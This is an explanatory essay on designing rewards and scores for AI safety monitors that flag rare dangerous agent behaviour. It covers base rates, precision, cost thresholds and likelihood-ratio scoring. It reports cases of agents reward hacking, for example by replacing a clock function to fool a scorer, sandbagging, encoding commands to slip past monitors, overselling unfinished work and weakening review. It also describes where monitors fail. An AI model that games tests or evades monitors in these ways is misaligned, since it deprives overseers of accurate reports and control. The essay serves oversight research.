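# How to score and reward rare alarms from AI safety monitors

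## What AI safety monitors do and why most of their alarms are false

An AI safety monitor is an automated system that reviews another AI system's activity and reports possible danger. Developers need monitors because AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software) produce far more activity than people can read. The monitor is usually a language model too. Its report, called an alarm or flag, may be a simple yes or no, or it may include a score or probability. A person or a stronger AI system then checks the flagged case. This step, called adjudication, is slower and more expensive than monitoring.

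Most of the behaviour that worries developers is rare, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. These are a nuisance for the people who read them, but a harder problem for a developer who wants to train the monitor. Training requires a numerical score for every report, and a sensible scoring method has to favour a good monitor even though most of its alarms are false.

### What a monitor reads, and who reads its flags

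A monitor works mainly from the transcript, the record of one agent's run at a task. The transcript contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls (commands, searches and file edits) and their results. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it where the developer has access to it.

How much an agent's written reasoning helps a monitor depends on the behaviour. In reward hacking, an agent cheats on its task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it, and the tampering is usually visible in the code. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately performs below its ability. A sandbagged answer can look like an honest failure, so the written reasoning may be the only evidence of intent.

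Monitors can also read internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it produces each word. A probe is a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in them. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes built to detect it. Probes need little enough computation to run in real time on large volumes of traffic.

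In misuse campaigns and covert sabotage, a failure may become visible only when an auditor analyses several transcripts together, according to *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* by Stein, Brown and colleagues. Even a very good monitor will miss such failures if it evaluates each transcript alone.

Inside an AI company, flags go to staff who can stop an agent or open an investigation. Other flags go to customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, can halt the conversation, and can send an alert to the customer's own systems. A flag from this service means that the agent's actions need review, but does not prove that the agent disobeyed anyone. The review runs while the agent works, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives.

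Outside investigators use the same tools. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents had done. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word-pieces long, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence. METR warned that one of its analysis models often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

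### Training a monitor by reward

A developer can rely on handwritten instructions for a monitor or train it with reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. During training, the monitor receives a transcript and produces a report. Once the truth about the transcript is known, or someone has judged it, a scoring rule turns the report and the outcome into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the monitor's parameters to make high-scoring reports more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, repeating the process over many thousands of transcripts.

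Training by reward is attractive because nobody has to write the ideal report for each case. The risk is that the algorithm responds only to the reward. If a flag earns less on average than silence, training pushes the monitor towards silence, even where people would have found its flags useful. Giving a small reward for every flag pushes the monitor towards raising too many false alarms. Developers can also train red-team agents by reward. These agents have more ways to collect reward without being useful, because they search for flaws and choose what to report.

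### One hundred dangerous transcripts in 100,000

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all transcripts that are dangerous, is 0.1%. Consider three monitors.

The silent monitor never flags anything. The noisy contrarian flags 10% of transcripts at random, so it departs from the prevailing view that a transcript is safe, but its flags give no information about which transcripts are dangerous. The informative monitor flags 90 of the 100 dangerous transcripts (a detection rate of 90%) and 1% of the safe ones (a false-alarm rate of 1%).

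One per cent sounds small, but there are 99,900 safe transcripts, and 1% of them is 999.

| Monitor | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Dangerous cases missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined |
| Noisy contrarian | 10 | 9,990 | 90 | 0.1% |
| Informative | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8.3% |

Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be right. For the informative monitor it is 90 out of 1,089, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

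$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless *f* is even smaller, so better detection barely raises precision. A monitor that caught all 100 dangerous transcripts at the same false-alarm rate would have a precision of 9.1%. For half of its alarms to be right while still catching 90 cases, the informative monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one in every 1,100 safe transcripts.

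A precision of 8.3% is still a large improvement over random review. A reviewer who picked transcripts at random would read an average of 1,000 for each dangerous one, compared with about twelve if they read only flagged transcripts. If each review takes ten minutes, finding a dangerous case takes about two hours instead of about 167. The unflagged transcripts are also safer than before, since only 10 of the 98,911 are dangerous, roughly a tenth of the original rate. The noisy contrarian's alarms have a precision of 0.1%, exactly the base rate, so reviewing them is no better than reviewing transcripts at random.

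Whether twelve reviews per real case is worthwhile depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a missed case does, and precision measures neither.

### A layered system at OpenAI

Companies reduce the burden by running several monitors in sequence, starting with cheap ones. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its strongest models and sending the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents encoding commands to get past other monitors and calling copies of themselves to evade restrictions. It had found no real instance of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging, the behaviours that would matter most, so OpenAI had no observed cases from which to estimate their base rates.

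By October the company had a more elaborate system, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes in numbered layers. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which check the model's internal activity at every word-piece it generates and escalate worrying signals. Layer 1 is a language model that acts as a reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People respond after these layers, with the aim of intervening before an incident gets worse.

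In the running example, suppose another reader checks the informative monitor's 1,089 alarms as a second layer, and that it also flags 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second reader keeps 81 of the 90 right alarms and about 10 of the 999 wrong ones. Precision rises from 8.3% to 89%, but the number of missed dangerous cases also rises, from 10 to 19.

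Real layers will do worse than this, because their mistakes are not independent. A transcript in which a security engineer legitimately tests a password system may look alarming to a probe, a reviewer and an investigator. If the second layer wrongly flags every transcript that the first wrongly flagged, it removes no false alarms. A later layer helps to the extent that it has evidence or skill that the earlier one lacked, which is presumably why OpenAI's layers differ in kind. A later layer can also discard a real case that an earlier one caught, so the first monitor's detection rate overstates the whole system's.

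OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has red-teamers attack the monitors. Testers can estimate the detection rate from simulated attacks if these resemble real ones, but they can't estimate the base rate this way, because they decide how many attacks to insert. Estimating how many real cases the monitors missed requires random checks of unflagged traffic.

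### How well current monitors do

The most useful public dataset for testing monitors is MALT, which METR released in October 2025 to find out whether its own monitors worked. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents attempting software and research tasks, drawn from 403 tasks and 21 models. People reviewed 2,690 of these and found 1,676 with some behaviour of concern and 1,014 that were benign. The remaining 8,229 are presumed benign, with an estimated label error of 6%, or around 490 transcripts, so some apparent false alarms in this part of the data would be correct. METR reported its monitoring results on the reviewed part only.

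METR searched existing runs for suspicious keywords and anomalous scores, and found 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It also looked for natural sandbagging but found almost none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them covertly or otherwise hold back. Models tended to mention these instructions in their reasoning, which would have revealed the sandbagging, so a second model edited the mentions out.

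Each monitor received a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and returned a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR chose the score threshold at which a monitor would flag 5% of benign runs, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the agents' reasoning made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect. Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages had little effect.

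These detection rates are close to that of the informative monitor, but the false-alarm rate is five times as high, and results on MALT understate how much this would matter in deployment. On 103 cases of reward hacking and 1,014 benign runs, METR's best monitor would raise about 90 right alarms and 51 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. In the running example, the same monitor would raise 87 right alarms and 4,995 wrong ones, a precision of 1.7%, because bad behaviour is much rarer there. METR warns that the frequency of bad behaviour in MALT is no guide to its frequency elsewhere, since the dataset's builders went looking for it.

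AUROC, a common summary statistic, also does not account for how rare bad transcripts are. It is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad transcript than to a randomly chosen good one, so it stays the same whether bad transcripts make up half of the traffic or a thousandth of it. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

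MALT is also too small to test a monitor at the low false-alarm rates needed when danger is rare. At a rate of 0.09%, half of the alarms in the running example would be right, but a monitor with that rate would be expected to flag only about one of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. That is too few to distinguish it from a monitor with half or double the false-alarm rate.

Some failures were plain mistakes. One agent, asked to make code run faster, replaced the clock function so that the scoring program would register a thousandth of the actual time. The monitor gave the run a score of 0 and praised its valid optimisations. Another failure was that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If nearly every flagged transcript has a score of 10, a developer can't separate strong suspicions from weak ones by raising the threshold.

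Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests in October 2026 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news summary of the study, attributes a 98% catch rate for reward hacking to GPT-5, which was already the best monitor in METR's tests, so the higher figure is not evidence that newer models make better monitors. The dataset also has so few natural cases that the rise from 87% to 98% amounts to eleven transcripts at most. The sandbagging result barely changed. The sandbagging examples are also artificial and, by METR's account, often obvious, so monitors could do considerably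 worse against a capable model that was really trying to hide.

The more sensitive a monitor is to real problems, the more false alarms its users must sift through. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a low ratio for a rare danger. A monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of cases were real problems. If only 0.1% were, the same monitor would raise about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

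Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested do not look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. They become less useful for this as the behaviour gets rarer. An analyst who knows a monitor's two error rates can subtract the expected false alarms from the total and work back to the base rate. In the running example, 1,089 flags with a false-alarm rate of 1% give the correct base rate, 0.1%. If the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the same flags give 0.21%, more than double the true rate.

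*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and also found a trade-off between misses and false alarms in most of them. Larger models are not always better monitors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that declare a task complete when it is not. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best language-model judge. When reviewer time is scarce, the number of real finds per hour of review is a better measure than AUROC.

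All of this leaves open how common misbehaviour is in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) measured two kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. One was overselling, where an agent makes misleading claims about its success, such as declaring unfinished work done. The other was monitor evasion, where an agent weakens testing or review without permission. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product.

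| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These figures also come from a monitor, so false alarms could in principle account for some of them. To reduce false alarms, Transluce refined the judging instructions against hand-checked sessions and had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent before accepting the verdict. The near-zero result on its own traffic suggests that these steps worked, since a judge with even a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 37 of those 3,671 sessions. It is harder to know how many severe cases the judge missed.

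The informative monitor would have a precision of 64% at a base rate of 1.9%, but only 8.3% at a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor that looks dependable on one company's traffic can therefore send another company's reviewers mostly false alarms, and this may well be because the second company's agents misbehave less often.

### What should a report earn?

A developer who wants to train the informative monitor needs a reward that scores it above the other two. A reward of one point for each correctly classified transcript doesn't do this. The silent monitor gets 99,900 points because nearly every transcript is safe. The informative monitor gets 98,991 because, compared with the silent monitor, it gains 90 points on the dangerous transcripts and loses 999 on the safe ones. Reinforcement learning with this reward would teach a monitor that finds 90 dangerous transcripts to stop reporting them.

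Rewarding only correct alarms has the opposite problem, since a monitor that flagged all 100,000 transcripts would be rewarded for every dangerous one. False alarms therefore need a penalty, but one small enough that a monitor can still score well when eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The developer must also decide how much to reward each report, including staying silent, and whether a confident alarm should earn more than a hesitant one.

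## Paying for correct alarms and charging for false ones

The simplest way to score a monitor is to count its right and wrong alarms and ignore how confident it was. This is called hit-rate scoring, and it includes both a bounty for each confirmed find and a percentage of correct answers. A developer can judge such a rule by working out which policy would earn the most under it, and for several common rules that policy is useless.

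### What each count rewards

If a monitor earns one point for each confirmed alarm and nothing otherwise, flagging a transcript never lowers its score, even when danger is very unlikely. In the running example, a monitor that flags everything earns 100 points and the informative monitor earns 90, even though flagging everything means reviewers must again read every transcript.

Rewarding accuracy, with one point per correct classification, favours silence instead, because flagging has the higher expected score only when danger is more likely than not. When the informative monitor raises an alarm, the probability of danger is still far below one half.

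Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the pooled results for March to May:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Of Finley's forecasts, counting both "tornado" and "no tornado", 96.6% were correct. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Compared with that approach, Finley's 100 tornado forecasts gained 28 correct answers and lost 72. But they were still informative. He correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and a district with a tornado forecast was about 15 times as likely as the average district to have a tornado.

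Accuracy is still a popular measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers at two of them, ICML and FAccT. Relying on accuracy can also produce classifiers that never raise an alarm in practice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that C4.5, a standard method for building decision trees, often prunes the tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare, so that every case gets the common label.

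Precision ignores the thousands of easy safe cases, but rewarding it discourages a monitor from raising less certain alarms. The expected precision of a batch of alarms is the average probability of danger across the batch, so adding any case less likely to be dangerous than that average lowers the score. Suppose a monitor has one transcript with a 95% chance of being dangerous and 89 with a 60% chance each. Its expected precision is 95% if it flags only the first and about 60% if it flags all 90. A monitor rewarded for precision would therefore flag only the first, even though flagging all 90 would catch about 54 dangerous transcripts.

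Researchers often combine precision and the detection rate in a single number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right alarms}}{\text{all alarms} + \text{all dangerous cases}}$$

A monitor can't get a high F1 by reporting only its surest case, but the score depends heavily on how common dangerous cases are. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667 if half of the cases are dangerous, but only 0.002 in the running example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict an agent's unethical action from the innocent-looking steps before it, using equal numbers of ethical and unethical cases. One very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which suggests that it flagged everything. It still beat all three specialised safety classifiers tested, whose averages ranged from 0.175 to 0.261.

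*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases. It instead reports a monitor's detection rate when the monitor flags fewer than 10% of benign transcripts. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but as a training reward it would not penalize false alarms below that limit. In the running example, a monitor could raise almost 9,990 false alarms without penalty.

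A developer could also fix the number of alarms, such as ten a day, and count how many are correct. The monitor's best policy is then to flag the day's ten most suspicious transcripts. It has to rank transcripts well, but doesn't need to estimate how likely any of them is to be dangerous. This suits a team that can review ten transcripts a day and has no better use for that time.

A fixed quota of ten alarms a day is a problem because dangerous transcripts don't arrive at a steady rate. If the developer's 100,000 transcripts come in at 1,000 a day, one a day is dangerous on average. If the dangerous ones arrive independently, about 37% of days will have none, and all ten alarms on those days will be false. If an attacker's campaign produces 30 dangerous transcripts in one day, at least 20 will go unreported. Allowing the monitor to raise fewer than ten alarms makes no difference unless false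 alarms are penalized, because otherwise an extra alarm can only add to its score.

### Setting the price of a false alarm

None of these rules lets the developer specify how many false alarms a correct alarm is worth. A better rule has three adjustable amounts: a gain *g* for a correct alarm, a penalty *m* for a miss and a penalty *c* for a false alarm. The monitor earns nothing for correctly staying silent.

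For a transcript with probability *p* of being dangerous, a flag earns *g* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Silence loses *m* with probability *p*. Flagging therefore has the higher expected reward when

$$pg - (1-p)c > -pm$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{g+m+c}$$

Elkan derives the same threshold from a table of costs. This threshold also explains the failures above. Rewarding only confirmed alarms sets *c* to zero, so the threshold is zero and the monitor flags everything. Scoring by accuracy is equivalent to setting *g* and *c* to 1 and *m* to 0, which gives a threshold of 50%.

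Suppose the developer sets *g* = 99, *m* = 0 and *c* = 1. The threshold is 1%, so the developer is willing to have up to 100 transcripts reviewed for each dangerous one found. The informative monitor now earns 90 × 99 − 999 = 7,911 points, and the noisy contrarian earns 10 × 99 − 9,990 = −9,000.

| Policy | One point per right alarm | One point per correct classification | 99 per right alarm, −1 per false alarm |
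|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 99,900 | 0 |
| Noisy contrarian | 10 | 89,920 | −9,000 |
| Informative | 90 | 98,991 | 7,911 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 100 | −90,000 |

Dividing 7,911 by 99 gives about 80, so at these prices the informative monitor is as valuable as one that caught 80 dangerous transcripts and raised no false alarms. Medical researchers call this calculation net benefit and use it to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth using.

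The developer doesn't need to set the reward and penalty exactly. With *m* at zero, the informative monitor outscores a silent one if the reward for a correct alarm is more than 11.1 times the penalty for a false one, because it raises 999 false alarms for every 90 correct ones. Random flagging loses points if that ratio is below 999, because there are 999 safe transcripts for each dangerous one. Any ratio between 11.1 and 999 ranks the three monitors correctly.

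But the upper limit depends on the base rate, and training sets usually contain a far larger share of dangerous cases than real traffic does. In the part of METR's MALT dataset that people reviewed, 62% of transcripts showed some behaviour of concern. With a reward of 99 for each correct alarm and a penalty of 1 for each false one, flagging everything in that set would score higher than the informative monitor could, because missing a tenth of the bad transcripts would lose more points than all the false alarms. A developer who trains on such a set has to adjust the reward and penalty to its mix of cases.

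In 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce responded to Finley with a measure that adjusts automatically, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.52 on this measure, and never forecasting a tornado scores zero. In the running example, the informative monitor scores 0.89, while the silent monitor, the noisy contrarian and a monitor that flags everything all score zero. Peirce's measure sets the formula's threshold at the base rate, which may be too low for a developer with few reviewers. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would reward alarms that are right only slightly more often than one time in 1,000. Murphy also credits Peirce with a formula for the average profit per forecast, quite possibly the first analysis of what a weather forecast is worth.

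A developer setting the prices can easily count the same harm twice. The gain and the miss penalty affect the threshold only through their sum, so paying 99 for a catch has the same effect on it as charging 99 for a miss. A developer who decides that a dangerous transcript is worth 99 false alarms and then does both counts the harm twice, which lowers the threshold to 1/199, or about 0.5%. To avoid such mistakes, Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from a single baseline, and finds a mistake of this kind in the costs supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Charging for misses also means paying to check unflagged transcripts.

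Rewards and penalties can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, a bank that refuses a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $20 payment only when it exceeds about 34%. A developer could reward a monitor more for catching an agent that is disabling its own monitoring than for catching one that exaggerates its success, and the monitor would learn to flag the first on weaker evidence.

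### The curl bug bounty

The software project curl maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. For years it paid a bounty for each confirmed security vulnerability and charged nothing for a wrong report. AI tools then made reports so easy to write that almost any chance of a payout made one worth submitting. By the project's own count, only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability in 2025, and maintainers had to spend time reading the others too.

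Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a Linux news site. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banning people didn't work well, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The declaration addressed the use of AI when the problem was wrong reports, and a ban penalizes a wrong report only if the reporter can't come back under another name. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

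The poor reports then disappeared, but the number of reports went up. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports in April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities, as in 2024. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. Almost every report now involved AI, and the tools had been getting better, so quality might have recovered anyway. The rise in volume does show that people will send many reports without being paid.

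By October the project was receiving about ten new reports a day during its worst week, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. On 26 October it began to require that reports of low or medium severity be filed in public, where more people could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that maintainers could quickly rate over 90% of submissions as less than high severity. Some people worried that researchers would mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg considered this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. This is to be expected, since they face no penalty for exaggerating.

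A monitor's precision can depend heavily on what counts as a correct alarm. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last proposed a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

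The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind. Part of the gap arose because the maintainers had been raising their standard for the lowest severity level. If a developer trained a scanner by rewarding only confirmed vulnerabilities, a change like this would alter the reward even if the scanner's findings stayed the same. Rewarding every real bug equally would not train the scanner to look for serious ones in particular. Stenberg thought the reports described the underlying problems accurately but labeled them vulnerabilities far too readily, and that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

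Another 25 findings from the scanner, all of low severity, arrived in the first week of December. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 December 2026 that the project had put off looking at them until after its next release.

### Fines for missed money laundering

Punishing misses can also cause too many false alarms. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts analysed the effects of these fines in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

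In Takáts's model, a bank monitors transactions and judges how suspicious each one is. It can't prove that judgment to anyone else, so the government essentially sees only whether the bank filed a report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. A higher fine makes the bank protect itself by also reporting transactions it finds less suspicious, so the average report becomes less informative. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, which helps investigators no more than reporting none.

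The threshold formula gives a simplified version of this result. Suppose filing a report costs the bank 1 and a correct report earns it nothing. With a fine of 99 for a miss, the bank reports transactions that have more than a 1% chance of being criminal. With a fine of 999, its threshold falls to 0.1%. If one transaction in 1,000 is criminal, a bank that did no monitoring would then be at the threshold for reporting every transaction.

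Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. In the simplified version, a fee of 9 would raise the bank's threshold from 0.1% back to about 1%, even with the fine at 999. The fee makes the bank bear some of the cost that its reports impose on investigators. Abolishing fines would not work, because monitoring is expensive and the bank would have little reason to do it.

An AI developer can easily make the same mistake as the regulators. After a monitor misses an incident, the natural response is to increase the penalty for misses. If the penalty for false alarms stays the same, the next version of the monitor will flag more transcripts, and reviewers with the same number of hours will read a smaller share of them.

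### What a yes-or-no flag leaves out

Even with well-chosen rewards and penalties, training rewards the monitor only for putting a transcript on the correct side of the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, a transcript with a 2% chance of being dangerous and one with a 90% chance produce the same flag. The monitor may be able to tell them apart, but training doesn't reward it for reporting the difference.

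This can waste a lot of reviewing time. Suppose 60 of the informative monitor's 1,089 flagged transcripts each have a 90% chance of being dangerous, and the other 1,029 each have about a 3.5% chance. The expected number of dangerous transcripts is still 90. A reviewer with time for 60 transcripts would find about 54 dangerous ones by reading the most suspicious first, but only about five by choosing flags at random.

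A single threshold also can't serve several decisions. A 2% chance of sabotage may justify ten minutes of reading, but a developer would probably want much stronger evidence before shutting down an agent in the middle of a customer's work. The right threshold for reading also changes if the developer loses half of its reviewers, and a monitor trained to give yes-or-no flags at the old threshold then needs retraining. Some scoring rules deal with this by averaging over many thresholds.

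Elkan recommends training a classifier on the original examples to estimate probabilities, then applying the decision threshold afterwards. A common alternative is to change the mix of training examples to reflect that some errors are worse than others. To get a 1% threshold from an algorithm that maximises accuracy, a developer would keep only one in every 99 safe examples. In the running example, that leaves about 1,009 safe transcripts and all 100 dangerous ones, of which the informative monitor classifies about 1,089 correctly and the silent monitor about 1,009. Elkan argues, however, that this rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods. A monitor that reported its probabilities could serve both the reviewer and the person deciding whether to stop the agent, each with their own threshold, provided that its reward encouraged honest reporting.

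## Scoring alarms by likelihood ratio

The probability that a transcript is dangerous depends on the monitor's evidence and on how common dangerous transcripts are. The likelihood ratio measures only the evidence. It is the probability of the monitor's report if the transcript is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same report if the transcript is safe. The informative monitor flags 90% of dangerous transcripts and 1% of safe ones, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. The noisy contrarian flags 10% of both, so its alarm has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

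The informative monitor stays silent on 10% of dangerous transcripts and 99% of safe ones. Its silence therefore also has a likelihood ratio, of about 0.10, and is evidence of safety.

### From a ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the rule becomes

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

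In the running example the initial odds of danger are 1 to 999. An alarm from the informative monitor raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of 8.3%, which is the monitor's precision. Silence lowers them to about 1 to 9,900. The contrarian's alarm leaves them at 1 to 999.

Precision rises with the base rate, but the likelihood ratio stays the same as long as the detection and false-alarm rates do. If half of all transcripts were dangerous, the informative monitor's precision would be 98.9%, but its alarm would still have a ratio of 90. A company whose engineers often test security tools may have safe transcripts that look more alarming, and if that raised the false-alarm rate to 2%, the ratio would fall to 45.

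A decision threshold can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If the developer wants a person to read any transcript with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, an alarm must raise the odds of danger from the prior of 1:999 to 1:99, which requires a ratio of about 10. Stopping an agent only when danger is more likely than not requires a ratio above 999.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, traces its use to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, in which Good took part. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Good considered one deciban about the smallest amount of evidence a person can perceive. The running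 example starts at −30 decibans, where zero would mean even odds. An alarm from the informative monitor adds 19.5 decibans, and silence subtracts 10.

### Why the observed ratio makes a bad reward

A developer can estimate a monitor's likelihood ratio from its record by dividing the share of dangerous transcripts it flagged by the share of safe ones it flagged. The ratio is a useful statistic but a bad reward, because it can favor a monitor that flags almost nothing. If a monitor flags one transcript and happens to be right, it has flagged 1 of 100 dangerous transcripts and none of the safe ones, so its ratio is infinite. Adding half a case to every count, a common statistical correction, only lowers the ratio to nearly 3,000, compared with 90 for the monitor that found 90 dangerous transcripts.

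Rewarding a high likelihood ratio discourages less certain alarms, just as rewarding precision does. At a fixed base rate, a higher ratio always means higher precision, so the two measures rank monitors in the same order. Rewarding the ratio has this effect even when a high ratio isn't due to luck, as with a monitor that consistently flags five dangerous transcripts and one safe one, for a ratio of 4,995.

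### Scoring the ratios that a monitor reports

The alternative is for the monitor to report a ratio for each transcript, which the developer then scores against the outcome. Speaker recognition has a standard way to do this. Its systems judge whether two recordings come from the same person, and the answer may go to a bank's login system or to a court, where the initial odds are very different. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a cost that scores the ratio without fixing those odds. The US standards institute adopted it for its speaker-recognition evaluation the same year, and NIST (2006) gives the formula, which in the terms of the running example is

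$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_D}\sum_{\text{dangerous}} \log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right) + \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{\text{safe}} \log_2(1+r)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reported ratio, and *N*<sub>D</sub> and *N*<sub>S</sub> are the numbers of dangerous and safe transcripts. C<sub>llr</sub> stands for the cost of the log-likelihood-ratio. A low ratio on a dangerous transcript raises C<sub>llr</sub>, as does a high ratio on a safe one, so a developer would use its negative as the reward.

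| Ratios reported | Average cost, dangerous | Average cost, safe | C<sub>llr</sub> in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Informative monitor: 90 for an alarm, 0.10 for silence | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90 on a random 10% of transcripts, 1 on the rest | 0.90 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

A monitor that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a loss of exactly one bit. The random monitor has a higher loss because it reports ratios other than 1 when its output provides no evidence. Most of the informative monitor's loss comes from the ten dangerous transcripts it misses.

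The cost also rewards honest reporting. Suppose the monitor sees a pattern that occurs in a share *a* of dangerous transcripts and a share *b* of safe ones. If it reports *r* whenever it sees the pattern, this adds half of

$$a\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right) + b\log_2(1+r)$$

to C<sub>llr</sub>. The derivative of this expression has the same sign as *b* − *a*/*r*, so the cost is lowest at *r* = *a*/*b*, the true ratio. If the informative monitor reported 900 instead of 90 for its alarms, its C<sub>llr</sub> would rise from 0.28 to 0.29. If it reported 9, it would rise to 0.33.

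For this to work, the developer has to average the scores for dangerous and safe transcripts separately. If every transcript had equal weight, the best report for an alarm would be the final odds, 0.09, and the score would again depend on the base rate. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, show that C<sub>llr</sub> is, up to scaling, the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) at even initial odds. C<sub>llr</sub> can also be used for training, as in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021), where the classifier is trained to minimise a version of it.

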